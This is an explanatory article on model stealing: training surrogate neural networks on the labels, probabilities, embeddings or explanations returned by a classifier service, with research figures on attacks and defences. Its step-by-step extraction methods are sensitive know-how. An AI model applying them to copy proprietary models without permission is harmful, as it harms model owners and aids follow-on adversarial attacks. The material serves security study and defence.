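# Stealing neural networks by training a surrogate on their answers

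## What it means to steal a model through its answers

In model stealing, or model extraction, someone who can use a machine-learning model but can't look inside it makes a copy of it. Usually the model is a neural network that a company trains, keeps on its own servers and charges customers to use. Customers send it inputs, such as photographs, and get back answers, such as the word "truck". A customer who saves the photographs and answers can train a second network on the pairs, and it will then behave like the first on many inputs. Researchers have studied the attack mostly on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes.

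The company's network is the target model, and the customer's copy is the surrogate model. Papers also call the copy a substitute, clone, knockoff or student. Each input sent to the target is a query. The answer may be a hard label, which names only the predicted class, or a soft label, which gives a probability for every class.

### What the service keeps hidden

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $a$, multiplies it by a matrix $A$, adds a second list $b$, and applies a fixed non-linear function $g$ to every result, so that its output is $g(Aa+b)$. Each number in that output comes from one neuron. A common choice for $g$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The architecture of a network consists of the types of layer, how many there are, how many neurons each has, and which function $g$ they use. The weights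 are the numbers in $A$ and $b$. During training, the owner adjusts them repeatedly until the network answers most labelled examples correctly.

Two networks can share an architecture and still differ in behaviour. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained two networks with the same published architecture, ResNet-34, and about 21 million weights each. The one trained from scratch classified 93.61% of the test images correctly. The other started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and classified 97.14% correctly. Networks that start from such weights are called pre-trained models, and they also matter to the attacker.

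An attacker who trains a surrogate builds the copy using only the inputs sent to the network and the answers it returns. Someone with access to the machine that runs the network might instead learn its architecture or weights from a side channel, which is information that leaks as the network runs, such as its timing or power use.

### One attack from start to finish

In one of the same experiments, the target was a SimpleNet network with about five million weights. It sorted images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour images 32 pixels square, into ten classes, and it was right on 91.76% of 10,000 test images. It returned only hard labels.

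The attacker starts with up to 45,000 images and ignores any labels they came with. The attacker sends each image to the target, which returns one class name. Some of these names are wrong, but the attacker keeps them all. Next, the attacker picks an architecture for the surrogate, here ResNet-18 with weights pre-trained on ImageNet, and trains it in the ordinary way, using the target's answers in place of human labels. Finally, the researchers run both networks on the 10,000 test images and compare the results, which a real attacker may lack the means to do.

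| Queries | Surrogate gives the true class | Surrogate and target agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.20% | 81.31% |
| 5,000 | 89.33% | 87.37% |
| 10,000 | 92.05% | 89.95% |
| 20,000 | 93.46% | 91.15% |
| 45,000 | 95.28% | 91.71% |

From 10,000 queries on, the copy is better at the task than the network it copies. When Oliynyk and colleagues trained a SimpleNet surrogate from scratch on the same 45,000 answers, it reached only 90.27%, so the copy's advantage must come partly from its ResNet-18 architecture and ImageNet pretraining. The set-up also favours the attacker because the images came from CIFAR-10, the dataset on which the target had trained.

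### From prediction services to image classifiers

Lowd and Meek showed in 2005, before the current wave of neural networks, how to recover the weights of simple linear classifiers by querying them. Most of the literature dates from 2016 onwards, according to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023). In 2016, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked the commercial services of Amazon and BigML, where users could upload data, have a model trained on it and pay for predictions. The researchers set up the victim models in their own accounts. They copied a logistic regression model on Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on BigML with 4,013 queries. The copies matched the originals on every input they tested.

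Those models were much easier to steal than a modern network. A logistic regression on $d$ input numbers outputs the probability $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)})$, which has $d+1$ unknowns in $w$ and $\beta$. Inverting the outer function turns each answer into one linear equation, so $d+1$ suitable queries are enough to find all the unknowns. In this kind of attack, called direct recovery, the attacker solves for the weights instead of training a surrogate.

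A neural network has no such tidy solution. To copy a small one with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknown weights, Tramèr and colleagues used gradient descent, the standard training method, to fit a network of the same layout to the target's probabilities. They called this equation-solving too, but in practice it was surrogate training. With 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 99.96% of test inputs. They also tested the obvious countermeasure of returning only class names, without probabilities. Their attacks still worked but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

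*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) counts 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 attack image classifiers, and 45 of the 47 use CIFAR-10 or the greyscale datasets MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The evidence on stealing image classifiers therefore comes largely from very small images.

### What the attacker knows, can do and wants

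An attack is less alarming if the attacker already has the target's training images than if the attacker starts with nothing. A threat model is a statement, made in advance, of the assumptions about the attacker. In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues found that few of the 47 papers stated a threat model explicitly, so they had to piece together their own scheme from the experiments.

The first part of that scheme is the data the attacker holds. This may be original data, drawn from the same distribution as the target's training set; problem-domain data, which shows the same kinds of things but comes from a different source; or unrelated pictures. In a data-free attack, the surrogate trains only on synthetic inputs. In the example above, with the limit fixed at 45,000 queries, agreement between surrogate and target fell from 91.71% to 87.83% when the images came from a different collection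 with the same ten classes, and to 78.78% when an image generator made them.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five levels of detail in a network's answers: the top class alone, the top class with its score, the scores of the best few classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw numbers (logits) from which the network computes its probabilities. Some services add an explanation, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the result. According to *Attackers Can Do Better*, every paper that compared hard labels (the top class alone) with soft labels (class scores) got better surrogates from soft ones.

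An attacker may also know the target's architecture and give the surrogate the same one. An attack is architecture-aware if it uses the target's architecture, whether the attacker knows, infers or measures it. Researchers disagree about whether this helps much. An attacker may also have a pre-trained model. A surrogate that starts from good weights needs fewer answers from the target. Only 18 of the 47 papers report how they initialised the surrogate, and only 7 report how they initialised the target.

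What an attacker can do depends mainly on the query budget, the largest number of inputs the attacker can send. Money, a daily cap, or monitoring that cuts off suspicious customers may set this limit. Money was rarely the obstacle in the early days. At the minimum price that Tramèr and colleagues recorded for Google in 2016, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the 45,000 queries in the example would have cost $22.50. Caps may restrict attackers more. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of practitioners in which outsiders could not query most deployed models at all and some models allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries, although unlimited access was the second most frequent reply. Most published experiments use between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, and data-free attacks usually need millions.

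Jagielski and colleagues identify theft and reconnaissance as the two motives for copying a model. In theft, the attacker wants a working model without paying for each prediction or for the labelled data used to train it. In reconnaissance, the attacker uses the copy to prepare another attack. For example, a spammer with a good copy of a spam filter can look for messages that get past the copy without alerting anyone, then send them to the real filter. An attacker may also study the copy to find out whether a particular person's record was in the target's training data.

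### Four ways to measure a copy

Which motive is in play decides what counts as a good copy. Write $f$ for the target, $\hat f$ for the surrogate, and take $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a model gives the true answer, which for the surrogate is

$$\text{accuracy}(\hat f)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{1}[\hat f(x_i)=y_i].$$

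Fidelity is the share on which surrogate and target give the same answer, right or wrong:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{1}[\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)].$$

Two models with equal accuracy can still disagree on many inputs. For example, if each model classifies eight of ten inputs correctly in a two-class task, but they make their errors on different inputs, they disagree on four of the ten.

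| Input | 1 to 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Surrogate | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Same answer? | yes | no | no | no | no |

Both models have an accuracy of 80%, but fidelity is only 60%. If the surrogate had instead erred on inputs 9 and 10, as the target did, fidelity would have been 100%, because with two classes each input has only one wrong answer. The surrogate's accuracy would be 80% in either case, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them.

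The CIFAR-10 surrogate with 45,000 queries has the same problem, but less severely. Oliynyk and colleagues also report that both networks were right on 89.84% of the images, and the rest follows by subtraction. The target made 824 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. The surrogate repeated 187 of them, gave the true class in 544 cases, and gave a different wrong answer in the remaining 93. It also erred on 192 images that the target got right. This copy would serve a thief very well, even though it reproduced fewer than a quarter of the target's mistakes.

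Accuracy and fidelity conflict once the target is imperfect. Whenever one model is right and the other wrong, they disagree, so fidelity cannot exceed 100% minus the gap between their accuracies. For this pair, the maximum is 96.48%. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’*, therefore treat accuracy as the goal of theft and fidelity as the goal of reconnaissance.

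Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Tramèr and colleagues tested agreement on realistic inputs, similar to the training data, and on random ones, drawn uniformly from everything the model accepts. With 1,112 queries, their copy of the small neural network agreed with its target on 98.17% of the realistic inputs and 94.32% of the random ones.

For reconnaissance the inputs of interest are often adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small deliberate change that makes a model switch its answer. Suppose the attacker makes $M$ of them against the surrogate, turning each $x_j$ into an $x'_j$ for which $\hat f(x'_j)\neq\hat f(x_j)$. Transferability is the share that also fool the target:

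$$\text{transferability}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M \mathbb{1}[f(x'_j)\neq f(x_j)].$$

This measure is the hardest to compare between papers because a larger change to the image fools more models, regardless of the copy's quality. Among the twelve papers whose settings Oliynyk and colleagues collected, the largest permitted change ranged from 0.01 to 0.9.

The last measure, functional equivalence, is all or nothing. It requires $\hat f(x)=f(x)$ for every possible input $x$, including inputs that look like static. It implies 100% fidelity on any test set, but no test set can establish it. Jagielski and colleagues rank accuracy as the easiest goal, because the surrogate needn't match any of the model's mistakes, followed by fidelity on a chosen distribution and then functional equivalence. They also proved that functional equivalence is out of reach in the worst case. One can build a two-layer network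 of width $3k$ whose output is zero except in a tiny region of its input space, which an attacker can find only by trying inputs. If each input number can take $p$ values, this takes on the order of $p^k$ queries. With 8-bit pixels ($p=256$) and $k=4$, a network only 12 neurons wide requires about four billion queries. Trained networks seldom behave this way, so attacks can still succeed on particular kinds of network.

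### Why the answers don't determine the weights

One might hope for more than equivalence, namely the target's actual weights. For a ReLU network this is impossible in principle, however many queries the attacker can afford. Consider a single neuron with incoming weight $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weight $v$, which contributes $v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$ to the next layer. For any positive $c$,

$$v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)=\frac{v}{c}\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(cwx+cb),$$

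because scaling a number by $c$ before the ReLU has the same effect as scaling it after. Take $w=2$, $b=-1$ and $v=3$. On the input $x=2$ the neuron contributes $3\cdot 3=9$. Double the incoming numbers to 4 and −2, halve the outgoing one to 1.5, and the contribution is $1.5\cdot 6=9$ again, as it would be for every other input.

The order of the neurons is arbitrary too. If the owner swaps two neurons in a layer along with their connections, the network computes the same sums in a different order. Twenty hidden neurons can be arranged in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders. The owner can also add a neuron that never affects the output. All these networks give identical answers to every query, so the attacker can at best learn which family of equivalent networks the target belongs to. In direct recovery, the attacker tries to find one member of that family, and any member is enough for a thief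 or a spammer.

### Stealing and distillation

The training step uses a long-established, legitimate technique called distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. When engineers use it to transfer what a large network has learned to a smaller one that needs less compute, they usually own the teacher. They can read its weights, train the student to match its inner layers as well as its final answers, reuse the original training data, and query the teacher as often as they like.

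Stealing a model differs from ordinary distillation in that the thief lacks the owner's permission and has restricted access to the target. The target is already trained, and the thief cannot see its inner layers, may not have its training data and can send only a limited number of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that distillation methods can still be used for stealing if they need only the outputs of a teacher that has already been trained. The surrogate need not be smaller than the target; the ResNet-18 in the example was larger than the five-million-weight network it was trained to copy.

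## How the surrogate learns from the target's answers

The attacker trains the surrogate with a loss function, a formula that measures how far the surrogate's answer to an input is from the target's recorded answer. Gradient descent adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce this difference. The loss function takes slightly different forms for soft and hard labels.

### The loss function

The softmax function turns a classifier's raw outputs, the logits $z_i$, into probabilities for the $K$ classes:

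$$q_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^K e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature. It is normally 1, and higher values spread the probability more evenly over the classes. Write $p$ for the target's probabilities on some input and $q$ for the surrogate's. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, averaged over all the inputs the attacker sent:

$$H(p,q)=-\sum_{i=1}^K p_i\log q_i.$$

For a given $p$ it is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. Pautov, Bogdanov and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks*, use the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead:

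$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{i=1}^K p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}=H(p,q)-H(p,p).$$

The subtracted term depends only on the target, so both losses have the same gradient with respect to the surrogate's weights. With a hard label, the attacker sets $p_i$ to 1 for the named class $c$ and to 0 for every other class, and the cross-entropy becomes $-\log q_c$. Pautov and colleagues also tried a weighted mixture of the divergence from the target's answers and the ordinary loss on the true classes. This was the strongest of the three attacks in their experiments, but the attacker must also have the true classes.

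### One training step in numbers

Suppose that a classifier knows three classes, and that target and surrogate see the same picture. At temperature 1, $\log q_i=z_i-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and differentiating the cross-entropy gives a very simple gradient:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i}=q_i-p_i.$$

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's answer | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Surrogate's answer | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
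| Gradient with the soft label | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Gradient with the hard label "cat" | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Surrogate after one soft-label step | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Surrogate after one hard-label step | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative entry raises the logit for that class. The last two rows subtract the whole gradient directly from the logits. Real training instead passes the gradient back through the layers and changes the weights slightly, which also changes the surrogate's answers to other pictures.

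Both steps raise the surrogate's probability for "cat". The soft-label step lowers "dog" from 0.30 to 0.27, closer to the target's 0.25, while the hard-label step lowers it to 0.18, well below the target's value. If the attacker keeps repeating the step, the soft-label gradient reaches zero once the surrogate's probabilities match the target's. The hard-label gradient is zero only at (1, 0, 0), which softmax approaches but never reaches.

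### What a hard label leaves out

A hard label gives only the most likely class, so it is the same whether the target assigns "cat" a probability of 70% or 99%, and whether the second most likely class is "dog" or "truck". The attacker therefore can't tell from it how close the picture lies to the border between two classes, or which class is on the other side. With three classes, a hard label carries at most $\log_2 3\approx 1.6$ bits, while a soft label contains two independent probabilities, to as many digits as the service prints.

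Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that the small probabilities a network gives to wrong answers hold much of what it has learned. A good classifier may give a photograph of a car only a tiny probability of showing a lorry, but a far smaller one of showing a vegetable. They trained a large network on MNIST's handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from the true labels alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's soft answers.

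They then removed every picture of a 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they raised a single number, the network's bias for the class "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. They chose the size of this correction using the test results, so the figure overstates how well the method works. Even so, the network can only have learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the larger network gave to "3" for images of other digits. Hard labels would not have included those probabilities.

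However, very small probabilities have almost no effect on the cross-entropy, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of both networks during training, to 20 in the 74-error experiment. A thief can't change the target's temperature, but can get the answer it would give at temperature $T$ by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1. This works because the target's probabilities are proportional to $e^{v_i}$, where $v_i$ are its logits. Jagielski and colleagues define distillation this way. At $T=2$, the answer (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) becomes (0.54, 0.32, 0.14).

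The gradient is then $(q_i-p_i)/T$. When $T$ is large compared with the logits, and both sets of logits average zero, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{KT^2}(z_i-v_i),$$

so the surrogate is in effect copying the target's logits. That is not always desirable. When Hinton and colleagues shrank the student to 30 neurons per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones, presumably because so small a network has no capacity to spare for the logits of very unlikely classes.

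### How much the probabilities add

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Isolation and Induction*, ran the same attacks with both kinds of label against four ResNet-18 image classifiers. In one attack, KnockoffNets, they sent the target 50,000 images from a different collection, such as handwritten characters to a clothing classifier. In the other, JBDA, they started with 150 of the target's own training images and made altered versions of them. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

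| Target's task | Target | KnockoffNets, soft | KnockoffNets, hard | JBDA, soft | JBDA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.46 | 99.39 | 98.84 | 73.00 | 72.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 93.89 | 71.58 | 57.95 | 71.09 | 67.80 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.71 | 79.55 | 69.60 | 26.19 | 25.59 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 76.63 | 50.89 | 27.44 | 4.82 | 4.09 |

Soft labels add between half a point and 23 points in the KnockoffNets attack, but never more than about three in the JBDA attack. One plausible reason is that a handwritten letter has no correct class in a clothing classifier, so the top label is close to arbitrary and any information is in the other probabilities. The two CIFAR results for JBDA are weak evidence either way, because those surrogates were nearly useless whichever labels they were trained on.

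The largest gain is on the task with 100 classes, where a class name alone omits the most information. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) also reports that returning only the predicted class hurts the surrogate more when there are more classes.

The benefit of probabilities also depends on whether the attacker wants to copy the target or fool it. In the experiments of *PRADA* (2018), probabilities raised the agreement between surrogate and target by at most three percentage points. They had a much larger effect on transferability, which rose from 48% to 65% with 50 starting images per class, or from 25% to 35% when the adversarial example had to produce one particular wrong class. Adversarial examples exploit the exact position of the border between classes, and soft labels describe that border better than hard labels do. An attacker who only wants a copy might therefore be content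 with hard labels.

### A target trained on a billion images

These targets are small, but Jagielski and colleagues also tried the method on one of the best image classifiers of its time. It had 193 million weights, and its owners had trained it on a billion Instagram images that outsiders could not obtain. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, its top prediction was correct for 84.2% of the test images, and the true class was among its top five predictions for 97.2%.

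The attacker in this experiment had the public ImageNet training images but ignored their human labels. The researchers sent the target either a tenth of the images, about 130,000, or all 1.3 million, and trained surrogates on the returned probabilities at a temperature of 1.5. They counted the attack as a success if the surrogate beat a network of the same architecture trained on the free human labels, since otherwise the queries would have been pointless. They also tested a service that reveals only its five highest probabilities. The table gives the percentage of test images whose true class is among the surrogate's five best guesses.

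| Surrogate | Images | Human labels | All probabilities | Top five only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 130,000 | 81.86 | 82.71 | 82.97 |
| ResNet, 200 layers | 130,000 | 83.50 | 84.81 | 85.00 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 1.3 million | 92.45 | 93.00 | 93.12 |
| ResNet, 200 layers | 1.3 million | 93.70 | 94.26 | 94.21 |

Surrogates trained on the target's answers were more accurate than those trained on human labels in every row, but only by 0.55 to 1.31 points. (The paper's text reports gains of 1.0 and 1.9 points with the smaller set, which don't match its table.) The best surrogate closed 0.56 of the 3.5 points between the target and the same model trained on human labels. Most of its accuracy came from public images and a public architecture. The attack worked by the researchers' own criterion, but the surrogate gained little of what the target had learned from its billion private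 images.

Hiding 995 of the 1,000 probabilities made no appreciable difference. Commercial services commonly truncated their answers at about that time. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* reports that Clarifai returned ten classes per image and Google Cloud Vision up to 20, out of more than 10,000. On this evidence, a truncated list helps an attacker about as much as the complete one.

### Learning from images the attacker never sends

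An attacker who has 1.3 million images but can make only 130,000 queries is left with 1.17 million images without answers from the target. Semi-supervised training lets the surrogate learn from these images too.

Jagielski and colleagues used two methods. The first gives the surrogate a side task for which the attacker already knows the answers. Each image goes in four times, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a second output layer has to name the rotation. With $R_j$ for the $j$th rotation, $r$ for the second output and $H$ for the cross-entropy, the extra loss over $n$ images is

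$$L_R=\frac{1}{4n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{4}H\big(j,\,r(R_j(x_i))\big).$$

To tell which way up a dog is, the network has to detect heads and legs, and both output layers share these features. On the target trained on a billion images, with 130,000 queries, the side task raised the 200-layer surrogate from 84.81% to 86.17%. This gain was slightly larger than the gain from using the target's answers instead of human labels. The 50-layer surrogate hardly improved.

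The other method, MixMatch, lets the surrogate guess the classes of the unsent images and then trains it on its own guesses, along with altered copies of the images. The researchers tried it on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with targets that scored 95.75% and 97.36%. These are the surrogates' accuracies:

| Task and training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
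|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, answered images only | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |
| SVHN, answered images only | 79.25% | 89.47% | 94.25% |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 95.82% | 96.87% | 97.07% |

With MixMatch, 250 answers trained a better surrogate than 4,000 did without it. But the leftover images were the target's own training images with the labels removed, and few thieves will have those. The result matters most for tasks where suitable pictures are plentiful and only the labels are expensive. For those tasks, a cap on queries protects the owner much less than the query counts of older attacks would suggest.

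### Services that return embeddings

Some services return embeddings instead of classes. They run an encoder, a network that turns each image into a long list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. Customers train their own small classifiers on the embeddings.

To copy an encoder, the attacker trains the surrogate to produce the same embeddings as the target. The simplest loss is the mean squared difference between the surrogate's embedding of an image and the target's. A contrastive loss pulls the surrogate's embedding toward the target's embedding of the same image and pushes it away from the target's embeddings of other images. *Can't Steal?* (2022) proposes an attack that uses this type of loss.

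An embedding reveals more about the target than a label does. In a comparison described in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022), a surrogate trained on the embeddings of a CIFAR-10 encoder reached 75.5% classification accuracy, while one trained on the labels of a classifier built from the same encoder reached 66.9%.

The attack also works outside the laboratory. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) copied Google's ImageNet encoder, OpenAI's CLIP and Clarifai's paid embedding service. Classifiers built on the copies were about as accurate as those built on the originals, and copying took much less data and computation than training an encoder from scratch.

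### Explanations and gradients

A service may also explain its decisions, especially about loans or jobs, where the person affected wants a reason. An explanation helps a thief more if it contains information specific to the target.

Two popular tools, SHAP and LIME, report which features of an input influenced the decision most. LIME also sorts continuous features, such as income, into bins and reveals the edges of the bin in which the input falls. An existing attack, Autolycus, used both kinds of information to choose its next queries. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the attack's components to find which one made it effective. Its experiments covered six tabular datasets and five kinds of classifier, including decision trees and logistic regression but no neural networks.

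Choosing features by SHAP's ranking instead of at random did not improve fidelity on average. The change was −0.16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35. LIME's bin edges raised fidelity by 6.66 points on average and by 40.9 in the best case. But the default edges are quartiles of the data the owner used to set up the tool, and they contain no information about the target. In the 12 cases where edges clearly helped, quartiles that the attacker computed from other data of the same kind worked as well as the service's own. The service's edges were clearly better, by 5.41 points, only when the attacker's data lacked more than half of the classes.

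Withholding the edges is weak protection. On data with continuous features, an attack that used no explanations beat Autolycus by 7.0 points, even when Autolycus used the edges. Magara and colleagues assume an attacker who has data from the right domain, sees probabilities and uses the same type of model as the target. They don't claim that the result extends to neural networks or to other explanations.

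Counterfactual explanations depend on the target. For a rejected applicant, they describe a similar applicant whom the model would accept, for example one with a higher income. Each explanation is therefore a point just across the target's boundary between rejection and acceptance. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, added these points and their labels to the surrogate's training data. Their targets were small neural networks that predicted income, reoffending and credit default. On the income data, 250 queries with counterfactuals gave a fidelity of about 92%, and 1,000 gave 94 to 95%. A surrogate trained on 8,059 answers without counterfactuals reached 81.28%.

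That comparison probably overstates the benefit of counterfactuals. The surrogate trained without them was 76.06% accurate, and about 76% of the people in that dataset belong to the lower income group, so it may have put everyone in that group. Counterfactuals prevent this failure because each comes from the opposite class, which balances the training data, but an attacker could balance the data in other ways.

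Treating counterfactuals as ordinary labelled examples can shift the surrogate's border away from the target's when the queries are imbalanced, according to *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025). Some later attacks correct for this by changing the loss function. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes others that instead obtain the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gives a pair of points on either side of the border.

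The most revealing explanation is the input gradient, which states how much the output would change if each input number changed slightly. On an image, it can be displayed as a map of the influential pixels. For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x+\beta$ the gradient is $w$ itself, so one query reveals every weight except the constant. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x),\qquad \nabla f(x)=\sum_{i:\,w_i\cdot x>0}v_iw_i.$$

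Only the active neurons contribute to the gradient. When the input crosses the point at which one neuron switches on, the gradient jumps by exactly $v_iw_i$, the product of that neuron's weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proves that such a network can be learned from gradient queries, and that the number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the input. For $h$ neurons it is on the order of $h\log h$, under certain assumptions about the weights.

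For deeper networks, researchers trained surrogates to match the target's gradients. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations, reports that a surrogate reached 95% accuracy on MNIST after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. For the larger networks VGG11 and ResNet-18, using gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold, at a lower accuracy. Gradients need fewer queries partly because each one contains a number for every pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain 7,840 numbers.

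It is unclear how well explanations would serve a more typical thief. Oliynyk and colleagues found no paper among the 47 on image classifiers in their 2025 review that trained a surrogate on explanations with real images from outside the target's data distribution.

### Coarser and distorted answers

If detailed answers help thieves, the owner can return only class names, which adds no running cost. In the KnockoffNets results above, this lowered the surrogate's accuracy by about ten points on CIFAR-10 and 23 on CIFAR-100. *Army of Thieves* (2023) notes that many services already return only a label.

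Withholding the probabilities harms honest customers. *QUEEN* (2024) points out that some of them use the probabilities to recognise inputs unlike anything in the training data. A label alone also doesn't show them when the model has low confidence in its answer.

The alternative is to keep the probabilities and distort them. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) states the usual limit on the distorted answer $\tilde p$, which is $\sum_i|\tilde p_i-p_i|\le\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$, so that honest users still get nearly correct probabilities. Suppose the target in the worked example returns (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) instead of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). "Cat" still comes first, but the gradient for the surrogate becomes (0, 0.20, −0.20), so training raises the surrogate's probability for "truck", which was already too high. The changes sum to 0.70, which is a heavy distortion, and a customer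 who needs to know how likely a truck is gets a badly wrong answer.

An early defence of this kind, in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018), cut the surrogate's agreement with the target by more than 20% on every dataset tested and left most of the target's labels unchanged. However, Guo and colleagues observe that a defence that preserves the top class fails against hard-label stealing.

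The paper that introduced InI tests it and three other later defences against both kinds of attack. MAD distorts the target's answers to turn the surrogate's gradient as far as possible from its proper direction. AM gives misleading answers to inputs that look foreign to the task. EDM divides the queries among several networks that disagree on such inputs. InI trains the target itself to answer foreign inputs uninformatively. The figures are accuracies in per cent under the KnockoffNets attack.

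| Defence | CIFAR-10, soft | CIFAR-10, hard | CIFAR-100, soft | CIFAR-100, hard | Target on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.55 | 69.60 | 50.89 | 27.44 | 76.63 |
| MAD | 70.31 | 65.07 | 37.36 | 18.58 | 75.44 |
| AM | 75.32 | 63.08 | 24.07 | 15.99 | 75.00 |
| EDM | 72.30 | 62.31 | 43.78 | 20.52 | 75.38 |
| InI | 69.54 | 60.33 | 9.71 | 22.01 | 75.50 |

An attacker can train on whichever kind of label works better, so the higher figure of each pair is the one to compare. On CIFAR-10, it is between 69.54% and 75.32% for all four defences. The surrogate would have reached 69.60% if an undefended service had returned only class names, so the distortion gave no extra protection there. On CIFAR-100, the surrogate trained against InI reached only 9.71% with soft labels but 22.01% with hard labels. The higher figure is less than half of what an attacker gets from undefended probabilities,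 but only about five points below what class names alone would have allowed.

How well a defence works also depends heavily on the attacker's images. When the queries to the clothes classifier were handwritten characters, AM cut the soft-label surrogate's score from 71.58% to 20.77% and the hard-label one's from 57.95% to 14.23%. Against JBDA, whose queries derive from genuine training images, the same defence left the surrogates at 67.73% and 66.28%, close to the undefended figures. MAD did better against JBDA when the surrogate trained on soft labels, reducing its CIFAR-10 score from 26.19% to 18.73%. With hard labels, the surrogate scored 24.89%, compared with 25.59% without any defence.

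The defences lowered the target's accuracy by between 1.1 and 1.6 points on CIFAR-100, and by much less on the easier tasks. InI runs as fast as an undefended network, but the other three were between 2 and 25 times slower. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) similarly criticises perturbation defences in general for either needing a lot of computation or distorting the answers heavily.

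Encoders are harder still to protect. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022) judges most existing defences for classifiers inadequate for them.

Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences for services that already return only class names. Both alter a small share of the answers, one by perturbing the inputs and the other by perturbing the outputs. They did not test stronger distortion because it is unacceptable where safety or quality of service matters. In most cases the surrogate lost no more than 1% of its performance, and they concluded that no current preventive defence stops label-only attacks on image classifiers.

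## Choosing real inputs to send

What a surrogate learns also depends on which inputs the attacker sends. An attacker with a million photographs and a budget of 10,000 queries has to choose which to send, while one with only a hundred has to create more inputs from them. The best-known methods come from four papers published between 2016 and 2020, and they differ mainly in what data the attacker is assumed to have.

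### Why unrelated photographs work at all

In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) copied a network that detects pedestrian crossings in satellite images. They had trained it on images from Europe, so more European images would count as original data. Satellite images from America and Asia served as problem-domain data, and 3.4 million photographs from ImageNet and Microsoft's COCO collection served as unrelated data. The owner of a target normally keeps the original data secret, and problem-domain images take some effort to collect, but unrelated photographs are free.

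A photograph of a kitchen can teach a surrogate something about crossings because a classifier assigns a class to every image it receives, even one unrelated to its task. The borders between its classes run through the whole space of possible images, so the class it assigns to any image shows which side of those borders the image falls on.

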